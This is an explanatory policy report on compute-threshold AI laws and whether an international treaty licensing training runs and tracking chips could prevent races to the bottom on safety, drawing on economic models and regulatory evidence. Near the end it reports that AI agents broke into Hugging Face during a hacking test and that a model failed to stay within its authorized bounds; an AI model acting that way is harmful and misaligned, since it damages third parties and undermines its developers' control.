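# Moving compute-based AI regulation to a treaty: can international rules stop races to the bottom on safety?

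## What compute-based regulation is and what a treaty would change

Compute-based AI regulation attaches legal duties to a model or its developer according to how much computation is used to train the model. The European Union has applied such rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026; New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. "Compute" means both the computation and the hardware that supplies it, mainly chips built for AI workloads, called AI accelerators. Nvidia's H100 is a common unit for comparing them. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies.

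Some researchers and campaigners want to go further and have international institutions, rather than individual countries, license the largest training runs and track the chips. They fear a race to the bottom, in which governments or companies keep lowering their safety standards to avoid losing to one another, until all are less protected than they wanted to be. Whether a treaty would help depends partly on what current laws require of developers, which is less than the word "regulation" may suggest.

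### Why regulators count compute

Regulators would like to identify dangerous models before anyone builds them, when there is nothing to test. At that stage, developers do know roughly how much computation they plan to use. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws rely on compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems early. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU AI Act's recitals likewise assume developers will know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish it, because training on this scale takes considerable planning.

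The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. For the language models that these laws mostly concern, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

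A developer can estimate a model's training compute before buying any computer time. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the three American state laws.

It can also calculate the same total from the hardware. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about 104 days. An outsider who knew how many chips ran, and for how long, could therefore check the developer's figure without seeing the model. The formula gives only an estimate, though. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Reinforcement learning, in which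 a model learns from its own scored attempts, adds computation that the formula doesn't include, because the model has to generate the attempts first.

Chips are also easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the treaty proposals made since 2023 and repeat a common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide, a government can deny chips to a buyer, and an inspector can count them. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so regulators can apply a hardware rule to a small number of firms. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, and anyone can copy them.

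Compute-based regulation makes sense only if compute is related to danger. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Neither link is exact. Scholefield and colleagues report the objection that scaling laws are observed regularities, not laws of nature. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, and a less direct one than capability.

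Alternatives to counting compute are harder to administer. Heim and Koessler (2024) consider several in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They find a model's architecture hard to quantify and know of no standard way to measure the quality of its data, according to Scholefield and colleagues' summary. Direct tests of capability come closer to what a regulator cares about, but they can be run only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute only as an "initial filter" to select the models that deserve a closer look.

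### Reporting, licensing, tracking and capping

A threshold marks a line. What happens to a developer who crosses it is a separate choice, and a government has four main options.

Reporting rules require the developer to tell the government or the public that the model exists, how the company manages its risks, or what has gone wrong. The developer does not need permission to go ahead.

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or before release, so the developer can be made to show that a model is safe. Under a reporting rule, a regulator who wants to stop a model has to show that it is dangerous. Writers on treaties disagree about who should have to prove what. In Scholefield and colleagues' account, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want "affirmative evidence of safety" from the developer, whereas Luca Righetti looks for tests that would persuade policymakers and the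 public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. A licensing decision needs evidence either way, and the tests are immature. Small changes in the wording of a test question can change the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has written that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Compute tracking applies to chips rather than models. It requires chip makers, chip owners and data-centre operators to record where accelerators are, who holds them and what large jobs they run. It is mostly useful for supporting the other measures. Without these records, a regulator must rely on the developer to report how much compute a model took, or whether the training run happened at all.

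A compute cap forbids training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, calls this kind of threshold "strict" and calls a threshold that triggers licensing or monitoring "regulated". Some proposals use both and set the cap above the licensing threshold.

Compute is only loosely linked to risk, and this matters more under some of these measures than others. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer loses some staff time to paperwork. If the model needs a licence, the developer loses weeks or months. Under a cap, the developer cannot build it at all, and the FLOP count alone decides this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against such use, arguing that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A supporter of caps can answer that, as long as nobody can test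 reliably for danger, a crude limit is better than a judgement no official is equipped to make. That answer seems fair for the very largest training runs but weak for smaller ones, where a ban would catch many ordinary models.

### What the laws require now

The table covers the four laws with compute thresholds that matter most here. Its sources are the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

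| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Applies from | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate risk; report serious incidents | August 2025 | Reporting and risk management |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Reporting and risk management |
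| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | January 2027 | Reporting and risk management |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Much as in New York, with the framework and a yearly independent audit from January 2028 | January 2027 | Reporting and risk management, with an outside check |

The last column is nearly the same for all four laws. They require developers to disclose information and have a plan for managing risk. None of them tracks chips, sets a cap, or makes developers ask permission to train a model.

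The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on evidence about that model, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

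Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single template that the three American state laws share. They count both integer and floating-point operations, and add the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. They reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through a route such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

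These laws do not set a level of risk that a developer may not exceed. Each company writes its own safety framework and chooses the danger thresholds and precautions in it. If the company fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and of up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit required in Illinois as a step from transparency to verification. That is correct, but the auditor checks the company's conduct against the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily.

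New York comes closest to requiring a licence. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois has a similar clause. New York's rule only superficially resembles licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not the safety of any model. A developer who fails to file it faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), a trivial sum for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

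The US federal government also had a threshold under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also required reports from companies hosting computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed above. The four current laws have no equivalent to this second requirement, which was a limited form of compute tracking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

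Neither the order nor the EU Act provided an independent technical way to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no mechanism for confirming that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model falls under them.

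### What would pass to an international body

Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons researchers give for acting internationally. First, the supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation between countries. Second, the harm from a dangerous model would also cross borders. Third, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Only the third reason is about a race to the bottom, and the other two might justify a treaty even if it proved wrong.

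The proposed treaty would make an international body responsible for two of the four measures, licensing the largest training runs and tracking the chips they use. Some versions also cap the size of training runs. Proposals differ over how much the body would do itself. It might issue licences directly, or it might certify that a country's own regulator meets a common standard, which is called jurisdictional certification. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits and have authority to pause projects with unacceptable risks. Most drafts also set lower thresholds than current laws do.

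Under a treaty, national authorities would still receive most incident reports, fine companies, hear lawsuits and regulate how people use finished products. They would also do most of the treaty's enforcement, because a treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules, requires each state party to perform its treaties in good faith and bars it from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking them. It also confirms that a treaty creates no duties for a non-party without that state's consent.

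Governments, not companies, would sign the treaty. If it forbade unlicensed training above some threshold, each state party would have to put that ban into national law, empower a regulator to enforce it, and punish companies that broke it. An AI developer that secretly trained above the threshold without a licence would be breaking national law. Its government would be in breach of the treaty if it had failed to pass that law or had knowingly ignored the violation, and the other parties would bring their complaint against the government.

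"Moving" regulation to a treaty is therefore a slightly misleading description. None of the four laws above includes licensing or chip tracking, so a treaty would have to create both, first as an international obligation and then in each party's legislation. The American laws also couldn't simply be carried over, because California, New York and Illinois are not states under international law and the US Constitution forbids them to make treaties. The federal government would have to join on their behalf. However, all three state laws let a developer satisfy certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, and California's yearly review must take account of thresholds in international standards.

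This report tests the claim that when each government sets its own rules, states and companies can gain by weakening safety standards, and fear of losing to a rival pushes others to weaken theirs. According to this claim, a treaty with common international rules for licensing large training runs and tracking AI chips would stop the race by removing that gain.

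## How competition between developers lowers spending on safety

An AI company that puts more money, staff and compute into safety has less left for making its models more capable, and it may have to release them later. Rivals that don't do the same can overtake it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for extra testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this pressure. In most of them, a rule that binds every company lowers the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on what the rule limits.

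### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

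A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second most capable team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

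Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3. The rival can beat this with a safety level of 0.25, which gives it a score of 0.35 and a 25% chance of success. It takes that chance because losing would give it nothing. The leader can win again by cutting its safety to 0.4, the rival can respond by cutting to 0.15, and the cuts continue until the leader reaches about 0.2. The leader's score is then 0.6, which the rival can match only by taking no precautions at all, and an AI built that way would certainly cause a disaster. The leader therefore wins, with about an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could win with a safety level of 0.4, and the risk would be 60%.

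The original model has no minimum safety standard, but one is easy to add. The table shows the results when a minimum of 0.7 applies to one team and when it applies to both.

| Minimum safety level | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.2 | 0 | Leader | about 80% |
| 0.7 for the leader only | 0.7 | just under 0.5 | Rival | about 50% |
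| 0.7 for both | almost 0.9 | 0.7 | Leader | about 10% |

When the rule binds both teams, the rival's best score is 0.6 − 0.7, or −0.1. The leader can beat that with any safety level below 0.9, so it chooses to be much safer than the rule requires. The leader still wins, and its expected payoff rises from about 0.2 to about 0.9, while the rival still gets nothing.

A rule that binds only the leader also reduces the risk, though by less. But the leader then loses the race, and its payoff falls to zero. It would have good reason to oppose such a rule, or to move somewhere the rule didn't apply, even though the rule would make everyone else safer.

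More teams usually mean more danger. Suppose enmity is 1, each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The paper's formulas then give a 50% risk of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. But extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

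Unexpectedly, information also raises the risk. Under the same assumptions, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% if everyone knows everyone's capability. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its precautions, while a team without any information takes a more moderate risk. A treaty that tracks compute could therefore increase the danger, since it would tell companies and governments more about their rivals. But this model assumes that each team chooses once and can't react to what the others do, and the result changes when teams can react.

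### When companies can watch each other and respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparation, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. When that company is above the threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits can happen at any time. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases.

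In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is the same everywhere above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how that risk compares with two numbers:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra profit growth that both companies get if both race, compared with both keeping to the pace of safety. If the risk is lower than this, racing pays better for both of them, and permanent pacing can't last.
- (1 − g)α is the growth that a company gives up if it slows down alone. If the risk is higher than this, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival never does, so permanent racing can't last.

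Between the two, either outcome can last, because each company will pace if it expects the other to and race if it expects a race. For g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9 (with a risk that rises gradually above the threshold) in which the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the beginning, and this difference is enough to make it race.

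The case for a common rule is strongest in this middle range, where both companies would rather pace but don't trust each other to do it. If the risk is lower, the companies would resist a rule. The public might still want one, because a disaster would also harm other people, and the model counts only the companies' lost profits. In the model, faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, so a treaty isn't the only way to achieve it.

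Information about rivals' progress now helps sustain pacing. If companies can hide their progress until they release a model, pacing in the middle range lasts only when the delay before rivals find out is short enough. With g = 0.5, a company that secretly went at full speed for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could notice. The rival could then start racing too, but it would not close that gap.

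Monitoring is not always enough, however. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that can't start again once they stop, and each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If they trust each other very little, they always race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can wreck an agreement, because each company would rather wait for the other to stop first. Still faster monitoring makes the agreement possible again. A treaty that relied on companies or states watching each other would therefore need to detect cheating quickly, and a partly effective system might be worse than its designers expect.

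### How much a common rule could achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI because they compete. In his model, three equal companies divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The model's dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

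Racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, get through this period in 18 months, and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would put 0.06% of their compute into capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

None of these numbers is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose 50%. The common rule is also very severe, nearly halting capability research for more than five years. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would lower the probability only to 47%.

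Gan finds two reasons why the companies race: arriving early brings a commercial prize, and each company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go, even though a catastrophe would ruin all three. The share of the problem due to the prize depends on which cause one removes first. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the probability of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule brings. If each company first had to count all the harm its own research might do to the others, the probability would drop to 33%, and the prize would account for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%.

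Both causes matter, and the 91% is better read as an upper estimate. Rules that made companies pay for the harm they cause would address only one of these causes, while a common limit on speed addresses both.

One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single company cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. In Gan's model, if all the companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the coordinated pace without any rule. But real companies publish late and keep a lot back, and published discoveries would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

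Gan's results also weaken the example of the 0.7 minimum above. When Gan requires every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies also race harder by moving compute from their customers to capability research. That can't happen in the Armstrong model, where safety and speed are a single choice, so a minimum for safety also limits speed.

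Gan probably exaggerates this effect. The companies in his model get no value from serving customers during the race, so they lose nothing by taking all their chips away from that work, whereas a real company would lose its revenue. His objection still applies to licensing, because a licence that only required a certain safety effort might leave companies free to speed up, while a compute cap would directly limit the size of training runs. Gan makes the same objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

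### The number of companies and the compute they hold

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the AI that eventually arrives is more dangerous. In Gan's model, where each added company brings its own compute, the probability of catastrophe also rises, from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

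When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win, according to a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work.

More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on which side of this cutoff the race falls. With only a few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the companies spend part of them on safety. In that case, a treaty that restricted everyone's compute could make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda, quoted in the summary, favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

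Models differ on what happens when one company promises to go more slowly. According to UChicago Harris, its competitors should slow down too if they believe the promise. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the commercial prize relative to what a company would be worth without it, and they may speed up when the prize is relatively small. Nobody has good measurements of that ratio for AI companies, so it would be unwise to base a policy on either answer.

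### What companies have done so far

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to develop less safely, and that the opponent's behaviour and how the first round went also had effects. But the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses they had not planned in advance, and the risk in their short game fell only on the player who took it. The behaviour of real companies is more informative, although that evidence is mixed.

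In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the Armstrong model, where the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. However, a change in a written promise doesn't show whether Anthropic then spent less on safety.

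Later in the year, companies did hold back, though no treaty required it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

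These decisions are hard to explain as a simple race to the bottom. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better, in which a company voluntarily slows down once the danger to its own profits is large enough. OpenAI had just seen its agents attack another company, and no business wants to sell a product that might attack its customers.

That also suggests where self-restraint will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace to them. Nothing would prompt companies to pause before a catastrophe that came without warning. The training pauses also lasted only weeks, while the common rule in Gan's model adds more than four years. The events of 2026 show that companies will stop briefly when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that companies would hold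 back for years while a rival caught up.

### Why companies ask for common rules

Leaders of these companies say they would like to go more slowly if the others did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. He answered, "I think so," in an exchange quoted at the start of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

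In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Amodei argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

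Amodei's essay proposes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This part of the plan slows a company the least, but it could still be useful. Evaluators who see unreleased models shorten the time a company can hide its progress, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this makes pacing easier to sustain.

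Critics suspect that companies have another motive for wanting rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead the market. Bueno de Mesquita suggests a less cynical motive in the UChicago Harris summary, which is that rules for everyone would relieve a company of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. The company would still be acting in its own interest, but the public would benefit too.

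The models can't show which motive is stronger. In both Gan's model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer competitors make the race safer, so a rule that kept newcomers out could both reduce the danger and enrich the existing companies. The companies' concern for safety would be more convincing if they supported limits that hurt their own business, such as a cap on their own training runs.

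These models also leave out countries. If one government had authority over every serious competitor, it could impose the common rule through national law. The argument for a treaty depends on no single government being able to regulate all the rivals, and on governments being tempted to go easy on their own companies.

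## Whether states weaken their rules to keep AI companies

A government that hosts AI companies can lose jobs, tax revenue and investment by regulating them strictly, and it may also fall behind in a technology with military uses. These risks can lead to regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep companies and investment. If this pressure is strong, governments are in much the same position as the developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who give up safety to avoid losing to one another.

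Studies of labour and pollution rules provide little evidence that governments generally race to the bottom. AI may be different, since politicians openly argue that strict AI rules would help foreign rivals, and some have removed or delayed rules while making that argument. It is hard to tell whether they would have kept those rules without foreign competition.

### How a lax rival can undermine a strict rule

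Suppose a country plans to require licences for large training runs. Getting a licence would take time and money, so some companies would train their models elsewhere, while others would stay and lose customers to foreign competitors that don't need a licence. The government foresees this and weakens or drops the rule. Other countries then have less reason to keep their own rules strict.

In a hypothetical case, the licence would cost the country's companies $3 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, half of it abroad, but $4 billion of business would move to a country without licences. The government counts only the effects at home.

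| Situation | Harm avoided at home | Cost of complying | Business lost | Net gain for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $5 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| Business can't move | $5 billion | $3 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| Complying costs almost nothing, so nobody leaves | $5 billion | 0 | 0 | $5 billion |
| All the harm falls at home | $10 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |

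In the first row, the country rejects the licence because it would lose business to another country, even though the world as a whole would gain $7 billion. Changing any one of the three conditions makes the licence worthwhile for the country.

Harm abroad is the least essential of them. If $8 billion of business could leave, the country would reject the licence even if all the harm fell at home. Harm abroad can also cause weak regulation without any competition. If no business could leave and the licence cost $6 billion, the country would still reject it, because it would pay the whole cost and get half the benefit. A treaty could help there too, though not by stopping a race.

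How easily a company can escape a rule depends on what the rule applies to. The EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, so a company that wanted to avoid it would have to give up its European customers. Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU, and Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) includes this among many similar warnings. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI stayed. A training licence would be easier to escape if it applied only where the chips are, because a company could build its next data centre in another country and still sell everywhere.

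Governments under this pressure may relax an existing rule or never pass one they would otherwise have wanted. Researchers call the second outcome "regulatory chill", and it leaves little evidence. Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin, quoted in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022), compared proving it to hearing "the bell that does not ring". Chill is probably more important for AI than the relaxing of existing rules, because most countries have few binding rules on advanced models.

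### Why competition might not lower standards

In the 1990s American lawyers often cited a race to the bottom to justify federal environmental law. Revesz (1997) restates his well-known objection in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*. He argues that a state competing for industry is selling a good, the right to operate there, and that competition between sellers usually benefits people.

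Revesz relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states compete for investment through taxes and environmental standards. Looser standards attract investment, which raises wages. Each state sets its standard at the point where a further improvement would cost residents as much in wages as they think it is worth. Oates and Schwab show that this is also the best result for society as a whole. In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996), one of Revesz's critics, separates the question of whether competition loosens rules from the question of whether people are worse off as a result. The phrase "race to the bottom" combines the two.

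The Oates and Schwab model fits advanced AI poorly because it leaves out pollution that crosses borders, and an AI catastrophe could harm people everywhere. Adler (2013) also favours competition between states, but only if they can't push the costs of their policies onto others. Revesz himself says that cross-border pollution can be a compelling argument for federal rules.

The model also assumes that large producers have no cost advantage over small ones. Revesz accepts that without this assumption, a company with market power can extract a standard that is too lax, and a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. Either could happen with AI, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models and only a few governments control the chips and customers those companies need.

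Revesz also objects that if a common rule stops states from competing on one kind of regulation, they may compete on another or on taxes. This applies directly to a treaty on safety licences, which would leave governments free to offer AI companies tax breaks or cheap electricity. That would waste public money, but it would probably be less dangerous than competing on safety.

Central rules can also fail to prevent the harm that justified them. The US Clean Air Act limited pollution in the air around factories. States could meet those limits by encouraging taller chimneys, which sent the smoke to neighbouring states. The country had two chimneys over 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A treaty that limited training compute could fail in a similar way if developers found other ways to make models more capable.

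Competition for customers can even raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell in California, and once they had paid for the changes, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more. The effect is strongest when the market is too large to abandon and the product is hard to make in different versions for different markets.

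Frontier models partly meet the second condition. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and sell it in many countries, so they cannot easily follow a training rule in just one market. A release rule is easier to limit to one market, because a developer can release the model there later or not at all. A large market could spread licensing abroad without a treaty by refusing any model from an unlicensed training run. But this would not affect a model that its developer or a government used only internally.

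There is some evidence that access to a large market can raise standards in this way. *Ex Ante Due Diligence*, a study in *International Studies Quarterly*, found that countries tended to strengthen labour protection before negotiating or signing trade agreements with the United States.

Trade may also raise standards by making countries richer. In Im and McLaren's model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, every country chooses stricter labour standards than it would without trade, because people with higher incomes want better conditions and because the country can pass some of the cost on to foreign consumers. However, when more countries join the world economy, standards can fall or rise depending on which countries are competing.

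### What happened to labour and pollution rules

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested whether competition for export markets had weakened workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively. For each country, they identified competitors that exported similar products and gave more weight to those that exported more. They then checked whether the country's own protection of these rights declined after its competitors' protection had, on the whole, worsened. They used two datasets, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

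They found no race to the bottom. A positive estimate would mean that standards fell together. The main estimates were 0.004 (standard error 0.025) for the first dataset and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) for the second, both smaller in magnitude than their standard errors. Several earlier studies had found a race, but they hadn't separated the effect of competitors' standards falling from the effect of those standards improving.

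Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill, where fear of competitors keeps a country from improving its standards. A country held back this way should improve its standards after its competitors improve theirs. They found no evidence that countries did this either.

These results offer only limited reassurance about AI. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi say that their finding may not extend to other kinds of competition, such as competition for foreign investment. Governments that try to attract AI companies are competing for that investment. The United States and China also compete for military power, which is a much stronger reason to weaken safety rules than exports of clothing or steel.

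The evidence on pollution is similar. *The Environment and Globalization* (Frankel, 2003) surveyed the research and found little statistical evidence that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation. *Upending Conventional Wisdom on Pollution, Trade and the Race to the Bottom* (BRINK News, 2019) reports that World Bank research also found that producers had not moved to countries with weaker rules in the way the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts.

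But some economists distrust such findings. In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor doubt that stricter rules have no effect on competitiveness. Some studies have odd results, such as that industries with high pollution-control costs are leading exporters, and they take this as a sign that the effect may not simply be small. Their doubts are about whether businesses respond to strict rules, and governments might keep the rules even if businesses do.

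Gareth Porter argued in a 1999 article that competition affected pollution standards mainly in industrializing countries, where it kept low standards from rising and left governments "stuck at the bottom". His account fits AI better than a race to the bottom does, since a country without AI licensing has none to abolish. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no such regulatory chill, which is evidence against Porter's explanation as a general rule, though they studied unions, not pollution.

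### Europe's postponement of high-risk duties

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original date was August 2026. The postponement didn't cover the duties that depend on training compute.

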